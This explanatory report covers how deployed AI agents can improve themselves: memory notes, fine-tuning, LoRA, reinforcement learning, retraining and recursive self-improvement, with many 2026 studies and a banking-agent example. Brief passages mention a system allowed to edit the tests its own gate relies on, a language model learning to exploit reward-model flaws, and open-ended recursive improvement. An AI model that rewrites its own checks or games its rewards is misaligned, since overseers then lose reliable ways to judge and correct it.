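# Whether AI systems can improve themselves, and what self-improvement would mean for firms that deploy them

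## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to improve itself?

An AI system improves itself when it helps produce a better version of itself or of its own outputs. The idea dates from the 1950s, when nobody knew how to build such machines, but it now covers much ordinary engineering. Chatbots revise their own drafts, software agents keep notes on earlier jobs, and companies use existing large language models (the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from very many examples) to write code for new ones. These activities differ in what changes, how long the change lasts and who checks it. A firm whose supplier promises a system that "learns" therefore needs to know which part of the system will change over time.

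### The parts of a deployed system

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in the simulated role of a bank's customer-service agent. The agent talks with a customer, searches 698 internal documents on products and procedures, and works on the accounts through tools, which are software functions it can call. It starts with 14 tools and can use 51 more only after finding them in the documents. In one example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the card's rules and transaction history require the agent to cancel it instead. The agent succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in the correct state.

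Such an agent is built around a model, whose weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it learned in training. Everything around the model is the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as model + harness and dates the term "harness engineering" to February 2026. The bank's harness includes the tools, any memory that survives from one conversation to the next, and the instructions that tell the model whom it serves and what it may not do. It also includes the control code, which passes the customer's message to the model, runs any tool the model requests, returns the result and decides when to stop. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) also counts the choice of model and its settings as part of the harness, so under that definition a firm that swaps one model for another has changed the harness's configuration.

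A bank can't easily tell which of these parts it should improve. In March 2026, the best combination of model and search method that Shi and colleagues tried completed about a quarter of the 97 tasks in a single attempt. When they gave the models exactly the right documents, the best one still completed fewer than 40%. Newer models have since replaced those, but the result shows that with better search alone, the agent would still have failed most of the tasks.

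### Fixed weights

A neural network consists of many simple units, and each connection between two units has a weight that sets how strongly one influences the other. Training adjusts the weights until the network responds usefully. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from an AI news site, uses the word "learning" only for this adjustment. In that sense, a deployed model normally does not learn. For example, its weights stay the same when a customer tells it that it did a good job.

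As a result, an agent that works out a difficult request today, unlike a human employee, starts from zero when the same request arrives tomorrow (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026). The classical remedy is to change the weights, but their paper, *Learning on the Job*, gives three reasons why firms seldom do this: the training infrastructure is expensive, new training can destroy old abilities (known as forgetting), and every update needs a fresh round of evaluation and safety checks. A developer can collect conversations and train a later model on them, but people run that training, and the bank's agent benefits only when somebody installs the result. *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, an Indian Express article on a March 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, describes the same arrangement, in which human experts collect the data, design the training and rebuild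 the model when conditions change.

Within a single conversation, however, a correction in the customer's third message affects the answer to the fourth, because the model receives the whole exchange so far as its input. Developers have greatly enlarged the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the optimists' argument that if an employee needs six months to become useful, and six months of experience would fit into the window, nobody would need to change the weights. That may be right, but the harness would still have to store those six months of text and supply them each time, because without them the model would be the same as on the first day.

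### Why the definition needs an evaluator

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of the research literature, defines self-improvement much as the opening sentence above does, but adds that an evaluator defines what "better" means. An evaluator is anything that assesses a candidate's quality, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a second model acting as judge, a customer rating or a person.

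The lost wallet case shows why the addition is necessary. Suppose the agent freezes the card, as the customer asked, and then stores a note to do the same next time. Customers who get what they ask for may well rate the service more highly, but a check of the database would mark every such conversation as a failure because the rules required the agent to cancel the card. The note is therefore an improvement when judged by customer ratings but a deterioration when judged by the database check, and the bank has to decide which evaluator counts.

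Ordinary business already produces verdicts of this kind. Tablan and colleagues mention whether the customer accepted the solution, whether an employee had to edit the agent's draft before sending it, and whether the result passed a compliance check. Their experiments instead used the simulated bank, where a program compares the final database with a known correct answer. No bank has known correct answers for live customers, so a real deployment would have to use the noisier signals from ordinary business.

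The definition also excludes improvements made entirely by people, because it requires that the system "takes part". If an employee reads a failed conversation and rewrites the agent's instructions, the bank has improved its agent, but the agent has not improved itself. The agent would take part if it drafted the new instruction, even if the employee decided whether to use it.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give this two-step process, a proposal followed by a decision, a simple formal shape. They describe a deployed system at episode t as a pair, πₜ = (θₜ, Sₜ), where θ stands for the weights and S for everything stored outside them that affects later behaviour, such as tools, code and memories. From the record of past episodes an updating process proposes a change, Δₜ. A gate then returns a decision, cₜ, which is either 1 or 0:

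πₜ₊₁ = Apply(πₜ, Δₜ) if cₜ = 1, and πₜ₊₁ = πₜ if cₜ = 0.

Their example is an agent that computes response times from a company's server logs and begins to fail when somebody renames a field. Retraining the model to fix such a small fault would be expensive and might damage other abilities. If the failure were only recorded in a note, the agent would have to work out the answer again each time. In the process they favour, the system writes a small adapter for the new format, adds a test for it, and keeps both only if all the checks pass. This is a proposal with an imagined case, so it is not evidence of how often such repairs succeed. It does show that the evaluator is in c. The system is also allowed to edit the tests that the gate relies on.

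### How long a change lasts

Chen and colleagues order the changes that a system can make during deployment by their persistence. With new weights added at the end, the order for the bank's agent looks like this:

| Change | Example | Where it is kept | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answer | The agent rereads its draft and corrects a fee | The text of the conversation | Until the conversation ends |
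| Session adaptation | A temporary update fits the model to the case in hand | Temporary weights | Until the session ends |
| Stored note, skill or tool | "For this card, check recent transactions before freezing" | The harness | Until somebody, or some program, removes it |
| New weights | A version trained on last year's cases | The model | Until another version replaces it |

The second row, test-time training, is the exception to the rule that weights stay fixed. The system updates its weights during use, for the current query or session.

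The last two rows differ more in how easily people can inspect and change what the system has learned than in how long it lasts. A note can outlive the weights, since a bank may keep its memory store when the developer retires the model. An employee can read, correct or delete a note, whereas Lin and colleagues object that an update to the weights is opaque and hard to govern. Persistence can also spread errors, because a wrong note stays in the store and affects every customer whose case retrieves it, while a wrong answer that the agent fails to revise harms one customer.

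### What is improved, and who validates it

Researchers have a term for nearly every variation of self-improvement (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve), but these terms are a poor way to classify the work. Chen and colleagues collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and classified them by two questions instead.

The papers are classified first by what the system improves. In 393 papers, it improves its behaviour during deployment, which covers the first three rows of the table. In 340, it generates data, rewards or other signals for training that changes its own weights. Another 318 try to improve the evaluator, and 139 concern systems that do AI research, whose results may be used in other systems instead. The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety.

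The other question is who validates the change, and they distinguish three degrees of loop closure. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change, as when an employee approves every note before the bank's agent may use it. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal accepts or rejects changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what goes into service. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its improvements without human review. A firm can ask who validates changes to any product, and the answer may differ between its parts. For example, an agent might store notes that nobody reviews but run on weights that are changed only after a long series of tests.

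The survey's main division comes from these two questions. Bounded self-improvement, which Chen and colleagues call "self-refinement", works against a fixed evaluator outside the system. It tends towards an end point, and people can measure its progress. Open-ended recursive self-improvement changes the system along with the criteria or the mechanism for improving it, so there is no fixed standard to measure progress against. An agent that is allowed to rewrite its own tests is a step closer to the open-ended kind, even if its work is modest. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study the bounded kind, with a human on the loop.

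That finding covers only published research, most of it very recent. The survey dates from July 2026 and 74% of its papers were posted that year, so citations cannot yet show which results will last. The collection is a sample, and its proportions partly reflect the search terms. Keyword rules did most of the sorting, a single annotator made the corrections, and about 54 of the 379 papers added in a second round are only marginally relevant. The most serious limit is that the leading AI companies, where one would expect to find the least bounded work, choose which of their work to publish. "Nearly all" is therefore good evidence about what researchers write papers on, but rather weak evidence about work at the frontier.

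Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both questions also take the objective as given. Even under careful audit, a bank's agent could steadily improve on tests that are based on a policy the bank should have dropped.

### Where the recursive idea comes from

The open-ended version is much older. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a good enough machine could be put to work designing "an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would follow. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) spelled out the argument that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses people in all such activities will design better machines than people can, and so will its successors. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber later supplied a formal model in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A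 Gödel machine starts with a program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. It may rewrite any part of its own code, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that making the change now yields more expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching further. This design also has an evaluator, namely a proof that the change is better according to a utility function that somebody wrote into the axioms. The machine cannot make any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, and with limited time and memory that may exclude many useful ones.

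### Developers and deployers

Companies now use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses. Some apply it to any feedback from AI that helps improve models, and others only to AI that improves models with full autonomy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* Self-improvement in the loose sense has been going on for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strict sense, a system able to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and states that the company, which makes the Claude models, has not yet reached that point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise reports that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

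These are statements by developers, the companies that train general-purpose models. A developer controls the weights and the training process, so its question is how much the current model can do to build the next one, and who checks that work. A deployer is a firm that uses an AI system in its own business, like the bank. It usually rents the weights and controls the instructions, the memory, the tools and some of the control code. Some firms can also hold the weights by running a model that is open to download, as Tablan and colleagues note of organisations that must keep their data in-house. For most deployers, the question is whether the agent gets better at the firm's work by doing it, and which employee or test approves the change.

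The agent can improve through its own notes or through new weights. Its notes accumulate in a store that the bank can inspect. New weights come from the developer, which tests them and releases them on its own schedule. Those tests don't cover the bank's rule about lost cards unless the bank supplied it.

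## How do fine-tuning, retraining and recursive improvement differ?

A bank that wants new weights for its agent can fine-tune the model it has, or wait for the developer to retrain or replace it. Both routes use the same small calculation, repeated a great many times. Recursive improvement is a separate matter, which depends on whether one round of improvement changes the method that produces the next.

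### How a weight changes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Training compares these probabilities with the correct next token. The loss expresses the error as a single number, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. It is zero if that probability was 1 and grows as the probability shrinks.

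The computer then works out the gradient, which states for each weight how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size.

A toy model with a single weight w has to choose between "cancel" and "freeze" in the lost wallet case. It gives "cancel" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). With w = 0, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.693. The gradient is −0.5, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises w to 0.05. After training on this one example, the probability of "cancel" is just over 51% and the loss is 0.668. In a real model, the same weights also help to produce answers about mortgages and opening hours, so training on one subject can disturb answers on another.

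The methods of fine-tuning all use this update. They differ in where the error signal comes from and in which weights may move.

### Imitation, and small add-on weights

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, or imitation. The firm supplies inputs with the answers it wants, and the loss measures how improbable those answers were under the model. The bank would need past conversations with the replies that a competent employee gave. Models learn a format or style quickly this way, but learning new facts is harder.

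In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues trained models on 8,000 facts the models could already recall and 8,000 they could not, then tested them on other facts they could recall before training. In the first pass or two through the data, a small model learned the question format and answered 93% of the test questions correctly. Its accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts, but did not fall when the researchers left those facts out. The main cause seems to be overlap between new and familiar names. Accuracy fell when the new facts used invented names that resembled real ones, but barely changed after even a million new facts about entities named with random codes. Penalizing the model for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself cut the decline to about 2 points. The models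 had at most 8 billion weights, so the figures may not hold for larger ones. Still, a bank's products tend to have ordinary names, so fine-tuning on them could cause similar losses. *InstructReplay* (2026) also cites earlier work in which looking facts up in documents beat fine-tuning for adding knowledge, so the bank's 698 documents are probably better left in the search system.

Full fine-tuning moves every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small add-on, the adapter. As Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* explains, it replaces each weight matrix W with

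W′ = W + γBA,

where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16 (the shared inner dimension of B and A), the adapter for that matrix holds 131,072, or 0.8% as many. One server can keep a single base model in memory and attach a different adapter for each customer.

LoRA determines only which weights are trained, so a firm can combine it with any of the methods described here, but an adapter can store only a limited amount. In experiments by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could store. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this capacity by training adapters to memorise random sequences. On a very small model, they found that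 LoRA stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. A firm that keeps adding new kinds of work may have more trouble with LoRA. According to *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026), LoRA often does worse than full fine-tuning on mixed data or data that arrive in stages, possibly because adapters use much less than their full rank.

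### Preferences, rewards and teachers

Preference training is for cases where nobody can write down the ideal answer but people can tell which of two answers they prefer. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score answers. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), where r is the score. Training then moves the language model towards answers that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method as necessary for subjective tasks, such as judging whether a reply is helpful. But preference training cannot supply knowledge that the raters lack. Raters who had never read the card rules, for example, might well prefer the reply that freezes the card. The reward model also only approximates what people want, and *What Broke & Why*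 (2026), a practical guide, warns that the language model can learn to exploit its flaws.

When a program can check the result, the developer does not need the reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts each task several times, the program scores the attempts, and the update makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely. This method requires tasks and a checker but no example answers, so it would suit the simulated bank well, since a program there already checks the final database.

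Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a model with 4 billion weights on 120 competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of it. It seems that most of the skill was already in the original model, and training taught the model when to use it.

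An experiment by Tan and colleagues shows a harder limit on reinforcement learning. They hid two-digit secrets in the answers of some training records. A model trained by imitation stored 92% of that information, while one trained by reinforcement learning stored none, because it hardly ever produced the secret by chance and so never earned a reward for it. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that each scored attempt provides roughly one bit of information, whereas a written example provides information in every token. This also explains why very small adapters are enough for reinforcement learning. However, the experiment used small models, and its results do not settle what much longer training of much larger ones can add.

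Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's answers, or the probabilities the teacher gives each next token, so the firm needs prompts and access to the teacher but no human labels. It mainly passes on abilities that some model already has, and a higher-scoring teacher is not always a better one. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two teachers with similar scores and found that the student learned more from the one whose way of reasoning was closer to its own. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), teachers that shared the student's origin improved it across many subjects, while teachers of a different origin helped mostly on the kind of task used in training.

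### Why fine-tuning does not survive a new base model

Retraining produces a new version of a model through a large training run, starting from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint. The leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so a model developer normally does this. A new base model can have broad knowledge and abilities that no adapter could hold, but the adapters customers made for the old model won't work with it.

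An adapter is a correction to particular matrices, and a new model may not contain them. When Alibaba replaced its small Qwen3 model with Qwen3.5, it cut the number of layers from 28 to 24, swapped three-quarters of the attention layers for a different type, and expanded the vocabulary from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested how such upgrades affect adapters that had learned 19 individual users' film-tagging habits. In the move to Qwen3.5, users who had to start again with the new model's standard adapter lost 15.4 percentage points of accuracy. Even when an update kept the same architecture and vocabulary, and the old adapter loaded without error, accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 18 of the 19 users were worse off.

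Training a new adapter on the user's labelled history repaired the loss, provided somebody had kept the labels. Heirloom, the paper's system, needs no labels because it uses the old personalised model to teach the new one, and it came within 1.7 points of labelled retraining. A supplier with many customers may have to retrain many adapters. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, give the example of 2,000 adapters at four hours each, or 8,000 hours of processor time for every change of base model. They found that an old adapter on an updated model still did better than no adapter, so some of its value carries over, but not enough to avoid retraining.

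Firms that rent a model don't choose when this happens. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with their base models, and it is due to retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Eight days earlier, it will stop existing customers from creating new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform, so they can't repeat the training there on a newer model. OpenAI explained to customers, in a statement quoted by the software company Tessl, that newer models follow instructions and formats much better than before. A good prompt may indeed replace the lost adapter in many cases, but a firm can reliably take only its examples and tests to the next model.

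### When the procedure itself changes

Suppose the bank fine-tunes its agent every month on cases that employees have corrected. The same rule selects the cases each time, and the same training program and tests follow. In symbols,

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, Dₜ),

where x is the system in service, D the new data and f the whole procedure that turns one version into the next. The agent may get better for years, but f stays as people designed it.

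In recursive improvement the procedure changes too, and the system has a part in changing it:

xₜ₊₁ = fₜ(xₜ, Dₜ)

fₜ₊₁ = R(fₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

R is whatever revises the procedure. If R never changes the procedure, the second equation can be dropped, leaving ordinary repeated updating. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, uses the same two equations with slightly different letters.

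Pu, Gao and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested code. The agent could change x by adding an instruction to its prompt to run the tests first. It could change f by revising the rule that picks its training examples, so that later training includes more cases of missed tests. It could change R by revising how it comes up with such rules, for instance by trying several candidates instead of adjusting one. Pu and colleagues reserve "recursive" for systems that change R and then use the result. For Han and colleagues, revising the selection rule is enough, so the same agent may be recursive in one survey and not in the other.

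Neither definition guarantees a benefit. A system can rewrite its training rules and learn more slowly afterwards.

### A cycle that keeps getting shorter

The attraction of changing f is that gains might compound. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, argued in an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times that development speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. A simple model shows how much could follow from that. Let the first development cycle take 12 months, and let each new version make the next cycle 20% shorter. The cycles then last 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on, and their total length is

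12 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

However many cycles there are, they all fit within five years.

| Cycles completed | Months, if every cycle takes 12 | Months, if each is 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 36 | 29.3 |
| 5 | 60 | 40.3 |
| 10 | 120 | 53.6 |
| 20 | 240 | 59.3 |

The example assumes its conclusion, though, because the explosion follows from holding the 20% saving constant for ever. By the twentieth cycle a developer would have about five days to train, test and release a new model, and some parts of that work may not shrink at all. If the saving instead halved each time, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, the cycles would level off at about 7.8 months. Six would fit into five years, compared with five if every cycle took 12 months. Both versions begin with cycles of 12 and 9.6 months, so nobody could tell from the first two cycles which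 one was happening.

The model also counts cycles without specifying how much better each version is. Chen and colleagues make the related theoretical point in their survey that recursive self-improvement need not be unbounded.

### What people mean by "recursive"

In its weak sense, "self-improvement" covers almost any feedback. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) includes systems in which a separate program revises an agent's instructions or its memory of skills. OpenAI wrote in mid-2026 that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Critics quoted in the article replied that agents that carry out engineers' requests are far from being able to manage the whole effort.

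The strong sense of "recursive self-improvement" is the older one. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, used the term in the 2000s for self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve. The computer scientist Zitong Yang applied a similarly strict standard in an interview for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026). He did not count AI-written code as recursive self-improvement, because people still chose which code the AI should improve and the AI could not yet judge its own results well enough. Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, must also have meant the strong sense when he told the same article that the chance of having it was around 10% within two years and 50% within five.

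Part of the dispute comes from conflating whether the procedure changes, as in the equations, with how much people still do, which is the subject of Anthropic's requirement of full autonomy. A bank could completely automate its monthly fine-tuning without ever changing the recipe, and the process would be autonomous but not recursive. If an agent proposed better recipes and an employee approved each one, the process would be recursive but not autonomous. Recursive improvement also doesn't require a single program to rewrite itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people, AI agents and automated tests can form the loop together, but adds that a growing share of work done by AI does not by itself show that each cycle makes the next one more productive.

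### A comparison, and a test for products

| | What changes | Who does it | How often | What evaluates it | Does it compound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's notes | Text, skills and tools in the harness | The agent or an employee | After any task | Task results, ratings or an employee | Notes add up, but the way of making them stays the same |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all weights of an existing model | The deployer or its supplier | When enough new data have come in | Held-out examples, a reward or a checker | Gains can add up until the base model changes |
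| Retraining or replacement | All the weights, often the architecture too | The developer | On the developer's schedule | The developer's tests, then the deployer's | Only if the new version also improves later development |
| Recursive improvement | The procedure that produces updates | The system, with or without human approval | Whenever a revision passes its tests | The gains from later updates | Yes, if the new procedure keeps producing larger gains |

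A firm that is considering a "self-improving" product can use a scale from Han and colleagues, who ask what a system retains and whether the retained change helps it learn. Turned into questions for a supplier, it runs as follows:

1. After a reset, does the product do better than last month's version on new cases that it has never seen? If the gain disappears with the session, the product only adapts to the task in hand.
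2. Has the product changed the procedure that produces its updates, and did a later update use the new procedure? If not, the product may learn, but it learns by a fixed method.
3. If two identical copies receive the same data and the same computing budget, one updated by the old procedure and one by the new, does the new procedure produce the larger gain? Without this comparison, nobody can tell whether the revision helped or the product simply had more data.

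The bank can answer the first question itself by setting aside a few hundred recent cases and running both versions on them. The other two require records and experiments that normally only the supplier can provide.

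## Can a deployed agent learn from its work while its weights stay fixed?

An agent with fixed weights can learn from its work by keeping notes on finished tasks and reading them before later ones. In experiments published in 2026, this helped more with recurring situations than with unfamiliar ones, and lessons from one kind of work sometimes made the agent worse at another.

### From a finished task to a stored lesson

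The memory system that Tablan and colleagues attached to the simulated bank's agent learns after each conversation, in a fixed order:

1. The agent receives feedback. This is a verdict, a single bit that tells it whether the final database was correct. In some runs a failed agent also gets a correction, which lists the actions it should have taken.
2. The agent goes back over the conversation and writes one rule of the form "when this happens, do that". For the lost wallet, it might write: "When a customer with a lost wallet asks for a freeze on this card, check recent transactions and cancel the card instead."
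3. The memory system rejects malicious or worthless entries, merges duplicates, and files the rule under the question that a later agent would probably ask.
4. In a later conversation, the agent searches the store before it acts, and the model reads the rules it finds as part of its input.

The agent can't store anything while a conversation is still running, because it doesn't yet know whether its approach has worked. If it learns only that it failed, it may record only what to avoid. For example, it could learn that freezing a card was wrong without learning that cancelling would have been right.

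Other agents rewrite the instructions or the code they run on. Like storing notes, this changes the harness and leaves the weights alone. But a stored note affects only the conversations that retrieve it, whereas a new line in the agent's standing instructions affects every later conversation. Similarly, a bank can file a memo about one product or change the handbook that all its employees must follow.

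### Corrections on recurring cases

Tablan and colleagues ran all 97 banking tasks four times under each condition. Every agent could search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents, but the control agent kept nothing between attempts. Memory could therefore improve results only by adding something that document search did not.

| Model | What it learned from | Average success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
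|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Nothing (control) | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts and corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Nothing (control) | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdicts and corrections | 39.7% | 62 |

Verdicts alone raised Mistral Large's success rate to 1.6 times that of the control, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Sonnet 5 started from a much higher level and still improved by a factor of 1.6 with corrections, so the memory helps not only weak models. These averages understate the agents' final performance because they include the first attempt at each task, when the memory held nothing about it. With corrections, Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth.

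The agent attempted each task four times, so it may only have looked up the answer. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer talks differently each time and that the memory system has no access to the customer's hidden script, so the agent must recognise when a rule applies. But the learning was narrow. Late in the first round, the memory store held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the agents with memory did about as well in that round as the control. The researchers suspect that each task depends on its own rule. Their results are therefore evidence of learning on recurring cases, but little evidence about new ones. Learning of this kind would still be useful to a bank that handles lost wallets every day.

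The lessons seem to have done little harm to the agent's existing abilities. Mistral Large solved 13 tasks without memory and still solved 10 of them with corrections, a loss that could be due to chance.

The agent received better feedback than a firm can expect. The program's verdicts were perfect, and the corrections were complete, verified answers, which an employee would have to write in a real bank. Each condition ran only once. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for The Memory Company, which sells Spark, the memory system they tested, but they have released their data and test code for others to check.

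Newer models have overtaken the July scores. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), a November paper from Zep, another supplier of agent memory, the teacher model passes 57.2% of the same 97 tasks. Zep fixed some errors in the test, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, using a better model seems to have raised the score at least as much as corrections did for Sonnet 5, and a firm can do both.

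### When the work changes

The banking agent did the same job throughout. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the Quebec research institute Mila, tested agents on streams of tasks in which the job changes. Each stream has blocks of 50 tasks. Nobody tells the agent when a new block begins, and after each task it learns only whether it succeeded.

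In one stream, only the topic changed: the agent wrote queries for a motor-racing database, then for one on an online coding community, then for a medical one. Another changed the workflow, meaning the steps that a correct response requires. A third switched between quite different environments, and the last combined all these changes. The agents all ran on the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and learned by one of three methods:

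- ReasoningBank writes a note after each task and retrieves the most similar note for the next one.
- GEPA rewrites a section of the standing instructions.
- Meta-Harness can rewrite the instructions, memory, skill files and control code, but keeps an edit only if it improves results on the current work.

At the end of every block, the researchers tested the agent on separate tasks of each kind in the stream. For any one kind, let B be the accuracy before any learning. Plasticity is the gain by the end of the block in which the agent practised that kind:

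P = A(end of its block) − B

Stability measures the damage done while the agent was working on other things:

S = −(I + F)

I stands for interference, the average shortfall below B before the agent has practised that kind of work. F stands for forgetting, the fall in accuracy between the end of the block and the end of the stream. An agent that loses nothing scores zero. For example, GEPA's agent answered 52.5% of the racing questions correctly at the start, 60.0% after practising them and 50.5% after working through the other two databases, so its plasticity on that topic was +7.5 points and its stability was −9.5.

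| Method | Final gain | Plasticity | Stability | Final gain when only the topic changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | +3.7 | +6.2 | −4.3 | −1.7 |
| ReasoningBank | +2.5 | +3.3 | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| Meta-Harness | +1.4 | +2.2 | −2.1 | −1.5 |

*Percentage points. The first three columns are averages over the four streams.*

Learning helped overall, but the method that learned most also had the largest losses. The study used one model and mostly 50 test tasks of each kind, so differences of a point or two mean little, and the ranking might change in other settings. The causes of the losses are better established, because the researchers traced them in the agents' instructions and notes.

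Suppose the bank's agent handles requests from customers in the spring and forms from branch staff in the summer. Customers often leave out an account number, while the staff forms are always complete. The agent should ask for whatever is missing in the spring but act at once in the summer, because needless questions count against it.

Interference can begin before the spring. If the agent spent the winter searching databases for the auditors, it may now have instructions to look everything up, so it searches for the account number when it should ask for it. In the experiment, two blocks of database work cut GEPA's accuracy on incomplete requests by 6.8 points before the agent had handled any.

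An agent can overwrite what it has learned, for example by replacing "ask first" with "act at once". GEPA's agent had learned to ask for clarification in 29.8% of its attempts at incomplete requests. After a block of complete requests, it asked in only 11.2% of its attempts at incomplete ones, and its accuracy on them fell by 13 points. GEPA also lost lessons by condensing them. In the longest stream, it cut seven sections on databases from 3,386 characters to 1,034, and by the end its gain on the racing questions had disappeared.

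Separate notes avoid overwriting, but the agent may retrieve the wrong one. A customer and a branch employee can both write "move £200 to savings", and a search for similar wording won't show which lesson applies. By the end of the workflow stream, 52% of attempts at incomplete requests had ReasoningBank supplying a note from the complete ones. Its gain on incomplete requests shrank from 12.5 points to 4.5.

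Meta-Harness appeared stable in two of the streams, mainly because its test rejected at least half of the proposed edits and the agent learned little. The test covered only the current work, and in the longest stream it accepted an edit that replaced "ask first" in the instructions, memory and skill files together. Accuracy on the earlier work fell by 10.2 points. A test that also included old tasks might have rejected the edit.

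A firm can't count on a steady mix of work to solve the problem. Shuffling the longest stream so that all kinds of tasks arrived throughout cut GEPA's final gain from 5.8 points to 0.9, because the different kinds of work still had to share the limited space in one set of instructions.

### Why the two studies leave different impressions

A success rate 2.6 times as high and a gain of 2.5 points are closer results than they look. The agents that Chen, Huang and colleagues tested received only a verdict. With verdicts alone, Mistral Large rose from 6.4% to 10.3% on the banking tasks, a gain of 3.9 points. ReasoningBank, which Tablan and colleagues name as the closest earlier system to their own use of verdicts, gained an average of 2.5 points. The 2.6 multiple is so large because the starting rate was low and the agent also received corrections.

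The studies also tested different things. Tablan and colleagues gave the agent the same tasks again, whereas the other team used new tasks, including kinds of work the agent had not practised lately. A bank might therefore hope for large gains on recurring cases that employees have corrected, but should expect gains of a few points, or none, on the rest of its work.

In *Continual Learning Bench*, agents that simply kept their past experience in the context window did better than systems built to manage memory. The benchmark covers six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks, where related tasks share a hidden structure that an agent can discover as it works. Many agents also inferred too much from what they had just seen. In *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 connected tasks in each of five fields, working through the tasks in order generally helped, but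 the gains varied widely between models and fields. A firm could reasonably try plain transcripts before buying a memory system, at least while the transcripts fit in the context window.

### The cost of a growing library

A skill file holds a written procedure that an agent can load when needed, such as how to call a particular service. The Decoder's *Agent skills look great in benchmarks but fall apart under realistic conditions* reports a study that collected 34,198 skill files from public sources. With the right files already loaded, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55.4% of the tasks, compared with 35.4% without any. When the model had to decide which of the supplied files to load, the rate fell to 51.2%. When it had to search the whole collection, with the hand-picked files removed, the rate was 38.4%. Under those conditions a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, did slightly worse than without skill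 files (19.8% against 21.8%), partly because it spent effort on irrelevant instructions.

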